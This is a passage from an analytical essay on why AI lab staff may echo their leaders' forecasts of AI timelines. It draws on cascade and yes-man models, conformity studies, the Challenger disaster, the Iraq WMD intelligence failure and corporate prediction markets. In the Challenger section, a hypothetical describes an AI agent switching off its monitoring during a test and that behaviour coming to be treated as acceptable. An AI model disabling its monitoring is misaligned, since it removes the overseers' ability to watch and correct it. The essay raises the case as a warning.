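In the 1992 version of the model, undecided people toss a coin, and the chance of a wrong cascade is about 25 per cent. A hundred leads who pooled all their clues would almost never get the answer wrong. But Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when the clues are very weak, on average fewer than four people rely on their own clues before a cascade starts.

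A better-informed leader who speaks first makes this worse. Suppose her clue is right 80 per cent of the time, everyone else's is right 70 per cent of the time, and she says yes. If the second speaker's clue points to no, the chance that yes is correct is still (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63 per cent. He therefore says yes too, and the cascade begins with him. Everyone has behaved sensibly, but a group of fifty is right only as often as the leader alone.

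Real meetings rarely fit this model exactly, because it applies only when people give coarse answers and keep their reasons to themselves. If Carol says "yes, but my own project is going badly", the others can infer her clue. Colleagues also learn more from a forecast in years than from a yes or no, since someone who says 2031 after the leader has said 2027 reveals some private doubt. The danger is greatest where a lab reduces its judgement to a yes or no, as when it decides whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold.

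Cascades are also fragile. Everyone involved knows that the cascade rests on a few early clues, so a small piece of public news can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with what happens when people conform to avoid punishment, where the conformity tends to get more robust the longer it lasts. If a lab's staff dropped their leader's date after a single disappointing model, that would suggest they had followed it because they thought it was informative rather than out of fear.

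### Whom people say they follow

People can correct for shared sources only if they know about them. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a post on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that few people who quote a timeline have worked one out for themselves. People may then treat each other's views as independent when those views all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". The post recommends that people who haven't formed their own view say whom they are deferring to, and how, instead of just giving a median year.

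*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a later survey, from October 2022, in which 91 users of two such forums named up to three people or sources they deferred to most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

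None of these people ran a leading AI lab, so the survey is evidence that deference about timelines is common and concentrated on a few people, but not that anyone defers to chief executives. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so a respondent who named all three was not relying on three independent sources. The respondents were volunteers, and Clarke warns that they may have differed in what they counted as deferring rather than thinking for themselves. A commenter suggested that some would rather not admit to having no view of their own. No lab appears to have published its own staff's answers to the same question.

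### The loop between labs and outside forecasters

An engineer who suspects that everyone at his lab has adopted the leader's predicted date can check it against independent forecasts. But independent forecasters need data, and much of the best data comes from the labs.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is unusually open about what goes into its forecasts. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading lab would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo, who works there, moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster progress on coding tests, but the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also lists the fact that some lab researchers its forecasters respect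 kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI research would soon be automated. The forecasters gave this little weight, since many other researchers expect it later. They argued that it deserved some weight because if nobody at the labs expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour.

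By August, staff impressions had become central to the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced a model based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Surveys of Anthropic's employees had put coding uplift at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times, so uplift minus one had risen twelvefold, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-term trend.

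Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months instead, and said he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. He estimated current coding uplift at 2 times, below the employees' own figure, and guessed that an Automated Coder would require 20 times. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. The simple model reaches an Automated Coder in May 2028 if each doubling takes 5 months, and in November 2027 if each takes 3.5 months. Deferring to his two colleagues therefore moved his forecast later by about half a year.

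These updates changed the overall forecasts only slightly. Kokotajlo's median, which also drew on other methods, was November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, though Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance to dates after October 2070. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because models based on coding uplift, lab revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete had all given him nearly the same date. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he calls this agreement independent. He guessed the models' inputs before seeing the results, which makes their agreement better evidence. But he chose the inputs to all three, and according to a footnote, the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. If the three methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the methods together would provide only as much evidence as one and a half independent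 ones.

METR then estimated Anthropic's pace, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implied AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times faster than the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given under a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. They responded with a much bigger change to their forecasts. For this update they focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a lab would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slowed down substantially.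 They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source, though they checked it against other methods. They got mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher by extrapolating staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, but warned that such reports may be too optimistic. They got late 2027 by extrapolating a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May, because growth between the two dates was then slower than in most of the runs.

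Much of this evidence comes from one company. METR's team spent 11 weeks on its assessment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team used employee surveys, interviews with about 15 staff, and data on models, computing power and staffing. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes "forecasts of a future model's metrics", so METR's evidence included some of Anthropic's internal estimates. Readers cannot easily judge how much those estimates mattered, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, which depended on what Anthropic let it see.

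The last link, from outside forecasts back into the labs, is the least documented. The AI Futures Project's forecasters talk privately with lab researchers, who presumably read the results, but nobody has measured whether the forecasts change the researchers' own estimates. An Anthropic engineer who read the November update would have learned from METR's analysis of data from across the company, which he may never have seen. But the update also drew partly on his colleagues' survey answers. If he and his chief executive both took the forecast as outside confirmation of what Anthropic's staff already believed, they would be counting those answers twice.

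This arithmetic assumes that staff say what they think, but an employee whose manager will read the survey may have reasons not to.

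## Why staff may report something other than what they believe

An engineer who hears his chief executive predict automated research by 2028 and then writes 2029 in a staff survey may have changed his mind, or he may be giving a date he doesn't believe. His survey answer would be the same in both cases, so researchers have to vary how much he stands to gain by agreeing with the executive to tell which is true.

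*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) describes an experiment with 500 students in Lyon. Each group had one manager and three workers. The workers answered quiz questions, and the manager picked one worker to receive 10 points while the other two got 5. Everyone had already rated a painting, a piece of reggae and two political proposals from 1 to 100. The workers learned the manager's rating of one of these and could revise their own before the manager saw it.

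When the two ratings differed, workers moved towards the manager's in 57 per cent of cases. When chance decided who got the 10 points, they did so in only 32 per cent. The difference of 25 percentage points measures how much of the agreement was an attempt to win money. The remaining 32 per cent could reflect a wish to fit in or a real change of mind, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Workers who had done badly in the quiz shifted their ratings more. They had reason to, because managers rewarded agreement, though most managers cared more about quiz scores. The opinions involved were unrelated to the work, whereas a forecast of automated research is part of the work at a lab, so a manager could take an engineer's disagreement about it as a sign that the engineer is bad at the job.

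### Paying for agreement

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how a firm that wants honest answers can still end up paying workers to agree with their managers. In the model, a manager needs to estimate some quantity. A worker can learn about it by working hard, and the manager has a rougher estimate of her own. Nobody will learn the true answer in time to base the worker's pay on it. The manager can compare his report only with her own estimate, so she pays him more the closer the two are.

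Paying engineers more when their estimates are closer to their manager's does reward effort. Suppose the error in the manager's date for automated research has a standard deviation of four years, and the error in a careful engineer's date has one of three. If their errors are independent, the average squared gap between the two dates is 3² + 4² = 25. For a lazy engineer with a standard deviation of five years, it is 5² + 4² = 41. The careful engineer's date is closer to the manager's on average, so the careful engineer earns more.

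Once he has some idea of what she thinks, he has a reason to report something other than his own estimate, because the report that pays him most is his best guess at hers. Suppose his own evidence points to 2034, and he has picked up a hint that she favours 2028. As predictions of her estimate, both have a standard deviation of five years, so he gives them equal weight and reports 2031.

His private belief should move as well, since she has evidence of her own, but it should move less. As a guide to the truth, the hint has a variance of 4² + 5² = 41, against 9 for his own evidence. It therefore gets a weight of 9/50, which brings his belief down only to 2032.9. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

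| What he knows about her date | What he believes | What he reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2034 | 2034 |
| A hint, good to about five years | 2032.9 | 2031 |
| The exact date | 2031.8 | 2028 |

The manager wanted his evidence but gets a blurred version of it. If she knows that he goes halfway towards his hint, she can double the distance between his report and her own date to recover his estimate. But she doesn't know how far off his hint was, and that error raises the variance of what she recovers from 9 to 9 + 25 = 34. His evidence is then worth about a quarter of what it would be if he had told her his estimate directly. If he knows her date exactly, he copies it, so she learns nothing and may even take his 2028 as confirmation of hers.

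Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up this kind of incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. It seems unlikely that any lab has written such a contract for timelines. More plausibly, agreement affects pay through reviews and promotions. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, model employees competing for promotion and find that they become yes men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. Both conditions hold when a confident leader makes a forecast about the 2030s.

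The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment. Once her employees know it, she can no longer use their agreement with it as an incentive to work. A chief executive who names a date on a podcast does the opposite, which moves every employee to the bottom row of the table. Applying the model to chief executives in this way is an inference, since it doesn't include public statements and nobody has tested whether they have this effect at a lab.

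The effect may be weaker than the table implies. Staff may suspect that the public date is meant for investors and that she privately expects something later. Most engineers also answer to a manager several levels below her and would still have to guess that manager's opinion, though the manager has heard the podcast too. Hanson thinks real bosses advertise their opinions because their own bosses will judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A chief executive has investors and customers to impress.

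### Refusing to face bad news

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people who fool themselves, unlike Prendergast's worker, who always knows what he really thinks. Members of a group working on a joint project all see the same sign that it is going badly, and each can accept the bad news or find a reason to dismiss it. Dismissing it lets him go on enjoying the prospect of success, but he then puts more effort into a project that may not be worth it. Nobody in the model gains by pleasing a boss. The model also differs from an informational cascade, because nobody has private evidence for others to infer from his behaviour.

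Denial is more likely to spread when it harms other people. If a man's colleagues ignore bad news and their persistence adds to the damage, the truth becomes harder for him to face, because he would have to accept both that the project is failing and that they are making it worse. He then has more reason to deny the news himself. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If his colleagues' misplaced optimism does some good, as when a team keeps trying in a match it will probably lose, the news is less bad for him and he can accept it more easily.

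A group of equals can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

Here q is the prior probability that the news will be good. The project is worth θ_H to each person who works on it if the news is good and θ_L if it is bad. The share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues' choices is 1 − α. If a project has a 90 per cent chance of good news and is worth 10 in that case and −5 otherwise, the left side is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 and the right side is 5(1 − α), so the condition holds when more than 30 per cent of each person's payoff depends on colleagues' choices. Above that level, the same people with the same evidence could form either a clear-sighted group or a deluded one, provided their attachment to hope falls within a certain range.

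In a hierarchy, attitudes spread mostly downwards. Workers can lose their jobs if management ignores bad news and invests too much, while management loses little if a worker tries harder than the facts justify. Workers therefore have more reason to copy their manager's denial than the manager has to copy theirs. Realism spreads the same way. If labs resemble the model, Pachocki's public warning that no lab has solved alignment well enough should make OpenAI's staff more willing to face bad news about it. But the workers in the model respond to how their manager will act on bad news, so a warning might do nothing if the leader then continues at full speed.

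Bénabou expects collective denial mostly in ventures that use new and complex technology, usually pay off, and carry a small risk of disaster. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. His model is theoretical, though, and he knew of no formal study of such denial across a whole firm. He supports the model with case studies, including one of NASA, and with experiments on individuals.

The two models predict different answers on an anonymous survey. Prendergast's engineer, who knows his leader's date exactly, would write 2028 on a signed form and about 2032 on an anonymous one. Someone who has convinced himself that 2028 is right would write 2028 on both.

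They also differ on what employees do with their own money. A yes man who doubts the company's story would be expected to sell his shares quietly. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees kept on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, although they could have moved the money at nearly any point. Employees of the bank Bear Stearns still held 30 per cent of its stock on the last day. These holdings do not fit the behaviour of people who are only pretending to believe, although people also hold shares for other reasons, including inertia.

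Yes men will exaggerate a danger if their leader does, whereas people in Bénabou's model have no motive to suppress good news. A leader can keep yes men from matching her forecast by not sharing it, but this does little for staff who find the evidence itself unpleasant.

### What people do when they disagree with a group

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, a student sat with a group of actors posing as volunteers and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The actors gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Students went along with them in about 37 per cent of those rounds, although roughly a quarter of students never did. People judging alone almost never made a mistake. When Asch let students write their answers privately, conformity fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that the group had affected what students said more than what they saw.

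Later results of Asch's conformity experiment vary. Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 such studies from 17 countries in 1996 and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. In 1980 Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer ran the experiment with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, and got one conforming answer in 396. When they later tested young men on probation, with probation officers as the actors, conformity returned to about Asch's level. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the original design with 210 people in Switzerland in 2023 and found a 33 per cent error rate, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. For political opinions, where there was no correct answer, conformity was 38 per cent.

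Technical training may therefore protect people from conforming when the right answer is visible, but having something to lose may undo that protection. An engineer judging whether AI will automate research by 2028 can't see the right answer.

Workplace studies rely on self-reports, but they deal with real jobs. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can become habitual across an organisation. In their account, managers who dislike negative feedback, and who believe that they know best and that agreement is healthy, set up routines that discourage employees from speaking up. Employees then learn from each other that speaking up is pointless. In 2003, Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin reported that 85 per cent of the 40 employees they interviewed had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

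James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company. About half did not feel safe speaking up, though few could describe anyone who had suffered for doing so. In a 2011 paper, they traced the silence to rules that people carry from job to job and rarely check, such as never embarrassing the boss in public, never criticising something she feels she owns, and never speaking without solid data. These beliefs predicted silence even after accounting for the boss's behaviour.

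A chief executive's public forecast seems to trigger several of these rules at once, because she made it publicly, contradicting it could embarrass her, and nobody has solid data about a year as distant as 2032. An engineer could therefore keep quiet even if the executive would have been glad to hear his view.

Leaders can also silence people just by talking. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) had 20 student teams play a simulation of climbing Everest, in which each member held different information about matters such as weather, health and supplies. The day before, the researchers asked some of the team leaders to write about a time when they had power over someone. Teammates estimated that these leaders talked for 33 per cent of the session, compared with 19 per cent for the other leaders, and rated them as less open to ideas. Their teams achieved 59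 per cent of their goals, compared with 76 per cent for the other teams.

In a follow-up, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder using clues divided among the members. The Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* reports that in a further study, leaders listened more and their teams did better after the leaders were told that every member had something unique to contribute.

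These results need independent confirmation. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. The Many Co-Authors project has asked her collaborators where the data in each joint study came from, but it does not check their answers. If the results discussed here hold, they matter for forecasting because an engineer whose training run stalled may be the only person in the room who knows about it.

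### Why labs may be less prone to this

Labs hire people for being right about technical questions, and such people can gain by disagreeing. *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003) describes a worker who alone knows how good his information is. He can look competent by defying his boss, because doing so shows that he trusts his information. One commenter on Hanson's post wrote that disagreeing with management was more fashionable in most places they had worked, since "a geek always wants to look smarter than a suit". This would push reports away from executives' predictions. An engineer who privately expects automated research in 2032 might write 2036 to show his independence.

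A culture of technical correctness weakens Prendergast's assumption that nobody will find out the answer, but only for claims that someone can check soon, such as a forecast of next month's coding score. By the time anyone can check a forecast for 2032, the engineer who skewed it may work elsewhere.

Most engineers are paid to build models, and their managers may hardly notice what they say about timelines. If so, they have little reason to adjust a forecast to please anyone, but also little reason to think hard about it. Any pressure should fall mostly on evaluators and forecasters, who are paid for their judgements.

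Good researchers can find other jobs easily, so a manager's displeasure harms them less. Being able to leave also lowers 1 − α in Bénabou's model, because their colleagues' mistakes affect them less. This should help staff think clearly about the company's prospects, but it helps much less with catastrophic risk. Bénabou includes global problems such as climate change among those nobody can escape, and an engineer who quits a lab would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by its models.

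Staff at AI labs often argue openly with their leaders, some of them in public. Asch found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity by about three-quarters, so a few known sceptics may free many others to say what they think. In Bénabou's model, protecting dissenters also makes denial less attractive, since people expect the bad news to resurface. The protection has to be in place before the bad news arrives, because afterwards everyone may prefer not to hear it. Hanson suggests that bosses may pretend to want independent opinions while quietly suppressing them.

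### Owning shares in the story

Many lab employees own shares or share-like stakes in their company, whose value depends partly on whether investors believe its leaders' predictions. This gives an ordinary employee only a weak reason to lie. Imagine a lab of 1,000 people who each hold $2 million in shares, and whose share price would fall by 10 per cent if a published staff survey put the average forecast for automated research one year later. An engineer who believes 2033 but writes 2028 moves the average by 0.005 years. That protects 0.05 per cent of the value of the engineer's shares, or $1,000, and only if the lab publishes the survey. An evaluator with the same holding, whose finding could by itself delay a release and lower the share price by 10 per cent, has $200,000 at stake.

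Owning shares could have a larger effect on what staff believe. Bénabou cites a 2011 experiment in which Guy Mayraz gave some people a stake in a high price and others a stake in a low one, then paid both groups for accurate predictions. Each group's predictions leaned towards the price that would benefit it. During the American housing bubble, mid-level managers who had worked on turning mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. They lost their own money, so they had presumably believed what their industry was saying.

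A lab employee whose savings depend on automated research arriving by 2028 could come to believe in the date in the same way, without a manager asking him to. He would report that belief honestly, so an anonymous survey would not expose the bias. Comparing the estimates of staff with large and small holdings might expose it, if the lab accounted for believers being less likely to sell.

Staff who own shares don't always benefit from the same answer about risk. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay its sale, but it also draws attention to how capable the model is. Bénabou describes a pattern from the mortgage crisis that safety teams may want to watch for. Bank analysts understood fairly well how large the losses would be if house prices fell, but kept giving that outcome a very low probability even after prices had started to fall across the country.

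## Evidence from NASA, intelligence agencies and company forecasts

Outsiders have been able to compare leaders' claims, staff estimates and actual outcomes at NASA, US intelligence agencies and several large companies. None of these is an AI lab, so any conclusions about labs are inferences.

### The Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected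 to lose one.

NASA management was confident in the shuttle before the Challenger accident. In a February 1985 safety analysis, NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000.

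For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman recorded separate estimates of the chance of failure on a flight:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

He based his own estimate on the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise for every 500 missions an engine flies. Allowing for three engines and for failures that the crew could survive, he put the risk to a mission from surprises alone at no less than 1 in 500.

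The Marshall engineers reported to the managers in the top row, yet their estimate was more than 300 times higher, so any influence management's number had on them did not bring the two estimates close together. The Rocketdyne figure shows that the split was not simply between engineers and managers. Feynman also gathered some of these numbers in interviews after the accident, when hindsight may have made people more pessimistic.

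He offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to keep its funding by assuring the government of its success, or its managers may have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

NASA's standards for flying changed more than its engineers' estimates did. NASA had originally cleared an engine for a running time only if two others had run twice as long without failing. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although the old rule would have allowed about half that. Some then argued that a crack counted as a failure only if the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

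The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets had a similar history before their failure destroyed Challenger. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a test ring had failed. Officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so any erosion was a warning.

He compared the decision to keep flying to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct of this kind when she began studying the accident, but changed her mind. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she worked through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews. She found that engineers and managers had accepted the erosion together, and that the engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier risk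 assessments. From launch to launch, engineers and managers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. A safe flight then became a precedent for accepting the same damage again. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster contractor objected that cold weather might affect the rings, and NASA's managers went ahead anyway. One engineer later told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but said "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". In Vaughan's account, pressure from above came through tight budgets and a crowded schedule, which both engineers and managers took for granted, so nobody had to order anyone to change a number.

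She also describes how doubts disappeared as reviews moved up the hierarchy. At the lowest level, engineers held day-long arguments over thick packs of charts, and by the top level the review was down to two pages and ten minutes. This fits Feynman's second explanation, since a manager who sees only the two pages can sincerely believe the 1 in 100,000 estimate.

Something similar could happen at an AI lab even if no evaluator adopts the chief executive's view of the risk. Suppose an agent switches off its monitoring during a test. The lab investigates, adds a fix and releases the model, and nothing bad happens. When the next model does the same thing, the evaluators have a precedent for calling it acceptable, and a leader who has publicly called the company's models safe has no reason to ask for a stricter standard.

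### The estimate of Iraq's weapons

Until the middle of 2002, US intelligence analysts suspected that Iraq had kept a small stock of banned weapons, but were candid about how little they knew. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, in FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), describes how their estimates then became more alarming. The main dates are:

- 1 August 2002: the CIA told senior officials that a captured shipment of aluminium tubes was part of a nuclear enrichment programme. Most other agencies apparently did not share its confidence at the time.
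- 26 August: Vice President Dick Cheney said in a speech that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.
- 1 October: the agencies gave Congress a joint National Intelligence Estimate. It put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, when no earlier estimate had gone above 100.
- 4 October: the CIA published a version for the public with many of the qualifications removed.
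- March 2003: the United States and its allies invaded, and investigators later found no such stockpiles.

The agencies took the figure of 500 tons from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War and had no new information to support it.

Cheney's speech was more mixed than its famous line. In the White House transcript, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002), he called intelligence "an uncertain business" and admitted that nobody could say how soon Iraq would have a nuclear weapon. He also recalled that before the Gulf War analysts had told him Iraq was at least five years from a bomb, when it was perhaps within a year. He therefore had good reason to distrust cautious estimates, and any analyst who heard the speech could tell he was worried about underestimating Iraq's progress.

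Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts* argues that public commitment gives leaders a motive to bend intelligence. A leader who has privately made up his mind can ignore analysts who disagree. Once he has committed himself publicly and must persuade sceptics, disagreement from his own intelligence agencies hurts his case and their support helps it, because people assume that the agencies know secrets. British officials made use of this assumption in September 2002, when a member of the prime minister's communications staff suggested publishing a dossier on Iraq in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which would make it "more interesting to the media".

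Leaders can influence estimates without giving orders. Rovner describes officials asking analysts the same questions repeatedly, until some analysts suspected that the officials wanted a particular answer.

The commission that President Bush appointed to investigate, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, disagreed. It concluded in 2005 that the agencies "did not make or change any analytic judgments in response to political pressure" (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). Every analyst who had worked on Iraq's weapons told the commission the same. But the commission added that the analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom", according to The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*. War and Decision, a website that defends the administration, notes that a unanimous Senate committee report in 2004 had also found no such pressure.

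The commission instead blamed an old assumption. Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors, so analysts took it for granted that it was doing so again. Wald (2006), a member of the commission, writes in *Analysts and Policymakers* that analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. Hardly anyone considered that Saddam might have destroyed them and wanted his neighbours to think he still had them.

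But Wald also reports evidence that is hard to reconcile with an absence of pressure. Experts at the Department of Energy doubted that the tubes were for enrichment and said so in the estimate. By their own account, they still "went along" with the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, despite their private doubts, because their department didn't want to say otherwise just before a war. Only the State Department formally dissented from that judgment.

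Another reason to be cautious about the finding is that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence. Slate's *The Big Idea* also argues that the commission needed the agencies and the president to accept its reforms, which made a finding of political corruption awkward. Analysts' denials that they were influenced are weak evidence too, given how many estate agents denied that an asking price had affected their valuations.

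The political scientist Robert Jervis defended the analysts by arguing that they never gave in to similar pressure to link Iraq with terrorism. Nexon replies in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* that officials choose when to resist pressure, and do so where they think they can win. If so, the analysts' resistance on terrorism is weak evidence that they also resisted on weapons.

Cheney's speech can't have prompted the CIA's claim about the tubes, which the agency had made 25 days earlier. Pressure could still have come earlier that summer, which is when Rovner thinks it began. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the shift in the estimates "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, and that seems about right. There is a stronger case that pressure affected the analysts' expressed confidence than that it affected their basic belief that Iraq had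 weapons, which they had held for years. Wald notes that the original estimate contained 40 caveats and the public version dropped 15 of them.

At an AI lab, a leader's public date could likewise leave the staff's central forecast unchanged but remove the doubts attached to it. If staff privately expect automated research in 2030 but think 2040 is quite possible, the 2040 possibility is the part most likely to be left out of a document meant to support a leader who has said 2028. Rovner's argument also suggests looking for pressure after a leader has made a prediction that outsiders dispute. If the leader says the prediction is "based on internal results", the lab's internal estimates become useful for winning that dispute, though this is no evidence that any lab has distorted its estimates.

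### Betting markets inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price works as a forecast of the event's probability. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed third company ran for their employees. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) named the third company as Koch Industries, which makes basic materials.

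The study follows Google's markets from April 2005 to September 2007. They focused on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time, though many covered outside news or were just for fun. Anyone at Google could trade, and more than 1,400 people did, for a share of $10,000 in prizes each quarter. In 2010, Ford's markets covered weekly car sales and the appeal of possible new features. Koch's covered outside events such as commodity prices and elections.

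The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' experts. Mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was about a quarter lower for the market than for the expert at both Ford and Google, and 8 to 9 per cent lower at Koch. Ford's experts were the hardest to outperform, because the company planned production around their forecasts. But the Ford comparison covers only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the experts were only setting the ranges for people to bet on, and may not have tried as hard.

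Google's employees were too optimistic all the same. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, looked at questions with two possible answers, one of them better for Google. Traders paid an average price of 46 per cent for the better answer, and lost 26 points on it. It therefore came true in only about:

46 − 26 = 20 per cent

of cases, counting each question by how often people traded on it. The bias was largest for deadlines, which employees could influence. It did not show up clearly in forecasts of demand for Google's products, and for outside news the traders were slightly pessimistic. Koch's markets, nearly all about outside events, had almost no bias. Ford's traders overrated the new features, but at Ford an optimist always had to buy, so the data can't separate optimism from a general preference for buying.

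New employees were more optimistic than longer-serving ones, and so were friends of the people working on the project in question. Team members also appeared more optimistic, but that difference could have been due to chance. The mood of the company mattered too. The day after a 2 per cent rise in Google's share price, prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher, and the effect then vanished. People trying to impress their managers would have no obvious reason to try harder the day after the shares rose, so some of the optimism was probably sincere.

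Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that new hires, many straight from university, had not yet learned that a deadline at Google was often a goal rather than a forecast. Google officially advised teams to set goals they would meet 65 per cent of the time. A new engineer at an AI lab who hears "March 2028" could easily make the same mistake.

In the first months, traders overpriced good outcomes by about 20 points relative to neutral ones. The overpricing had disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. People who had traded more, or had won more, tended to bet against the common errors, and people who lost money were more likely to stop trading. The group improved partly because traders learned and partly because the people who left tended to be bad forecasters rather than people who disagreed with the boss.

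The study shows that staff will bet against an official goal when they can, though it did not measure what Google's leaders believed or how much they influenced the traders. After Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, one of its leaders told a meeting that the betting on this goal had been "extremely harsh", and joked that he was outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing". Google changed its plans and made the hire the next quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers asked for a market to be closed or limited after it forecast trouble with a project.

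Cowgill and colleagues also found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to bet the same way, while the bets of people on different floors of a building were no more alike than those of people in different cities. Google moved its staff around constantly, and employees' bets came to resemble those of their new neighbours only after they had moved. A lab that surveys a team sitting around one table may therefore be getting fewer independent opinions than it thinks.

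### Earnings guidance

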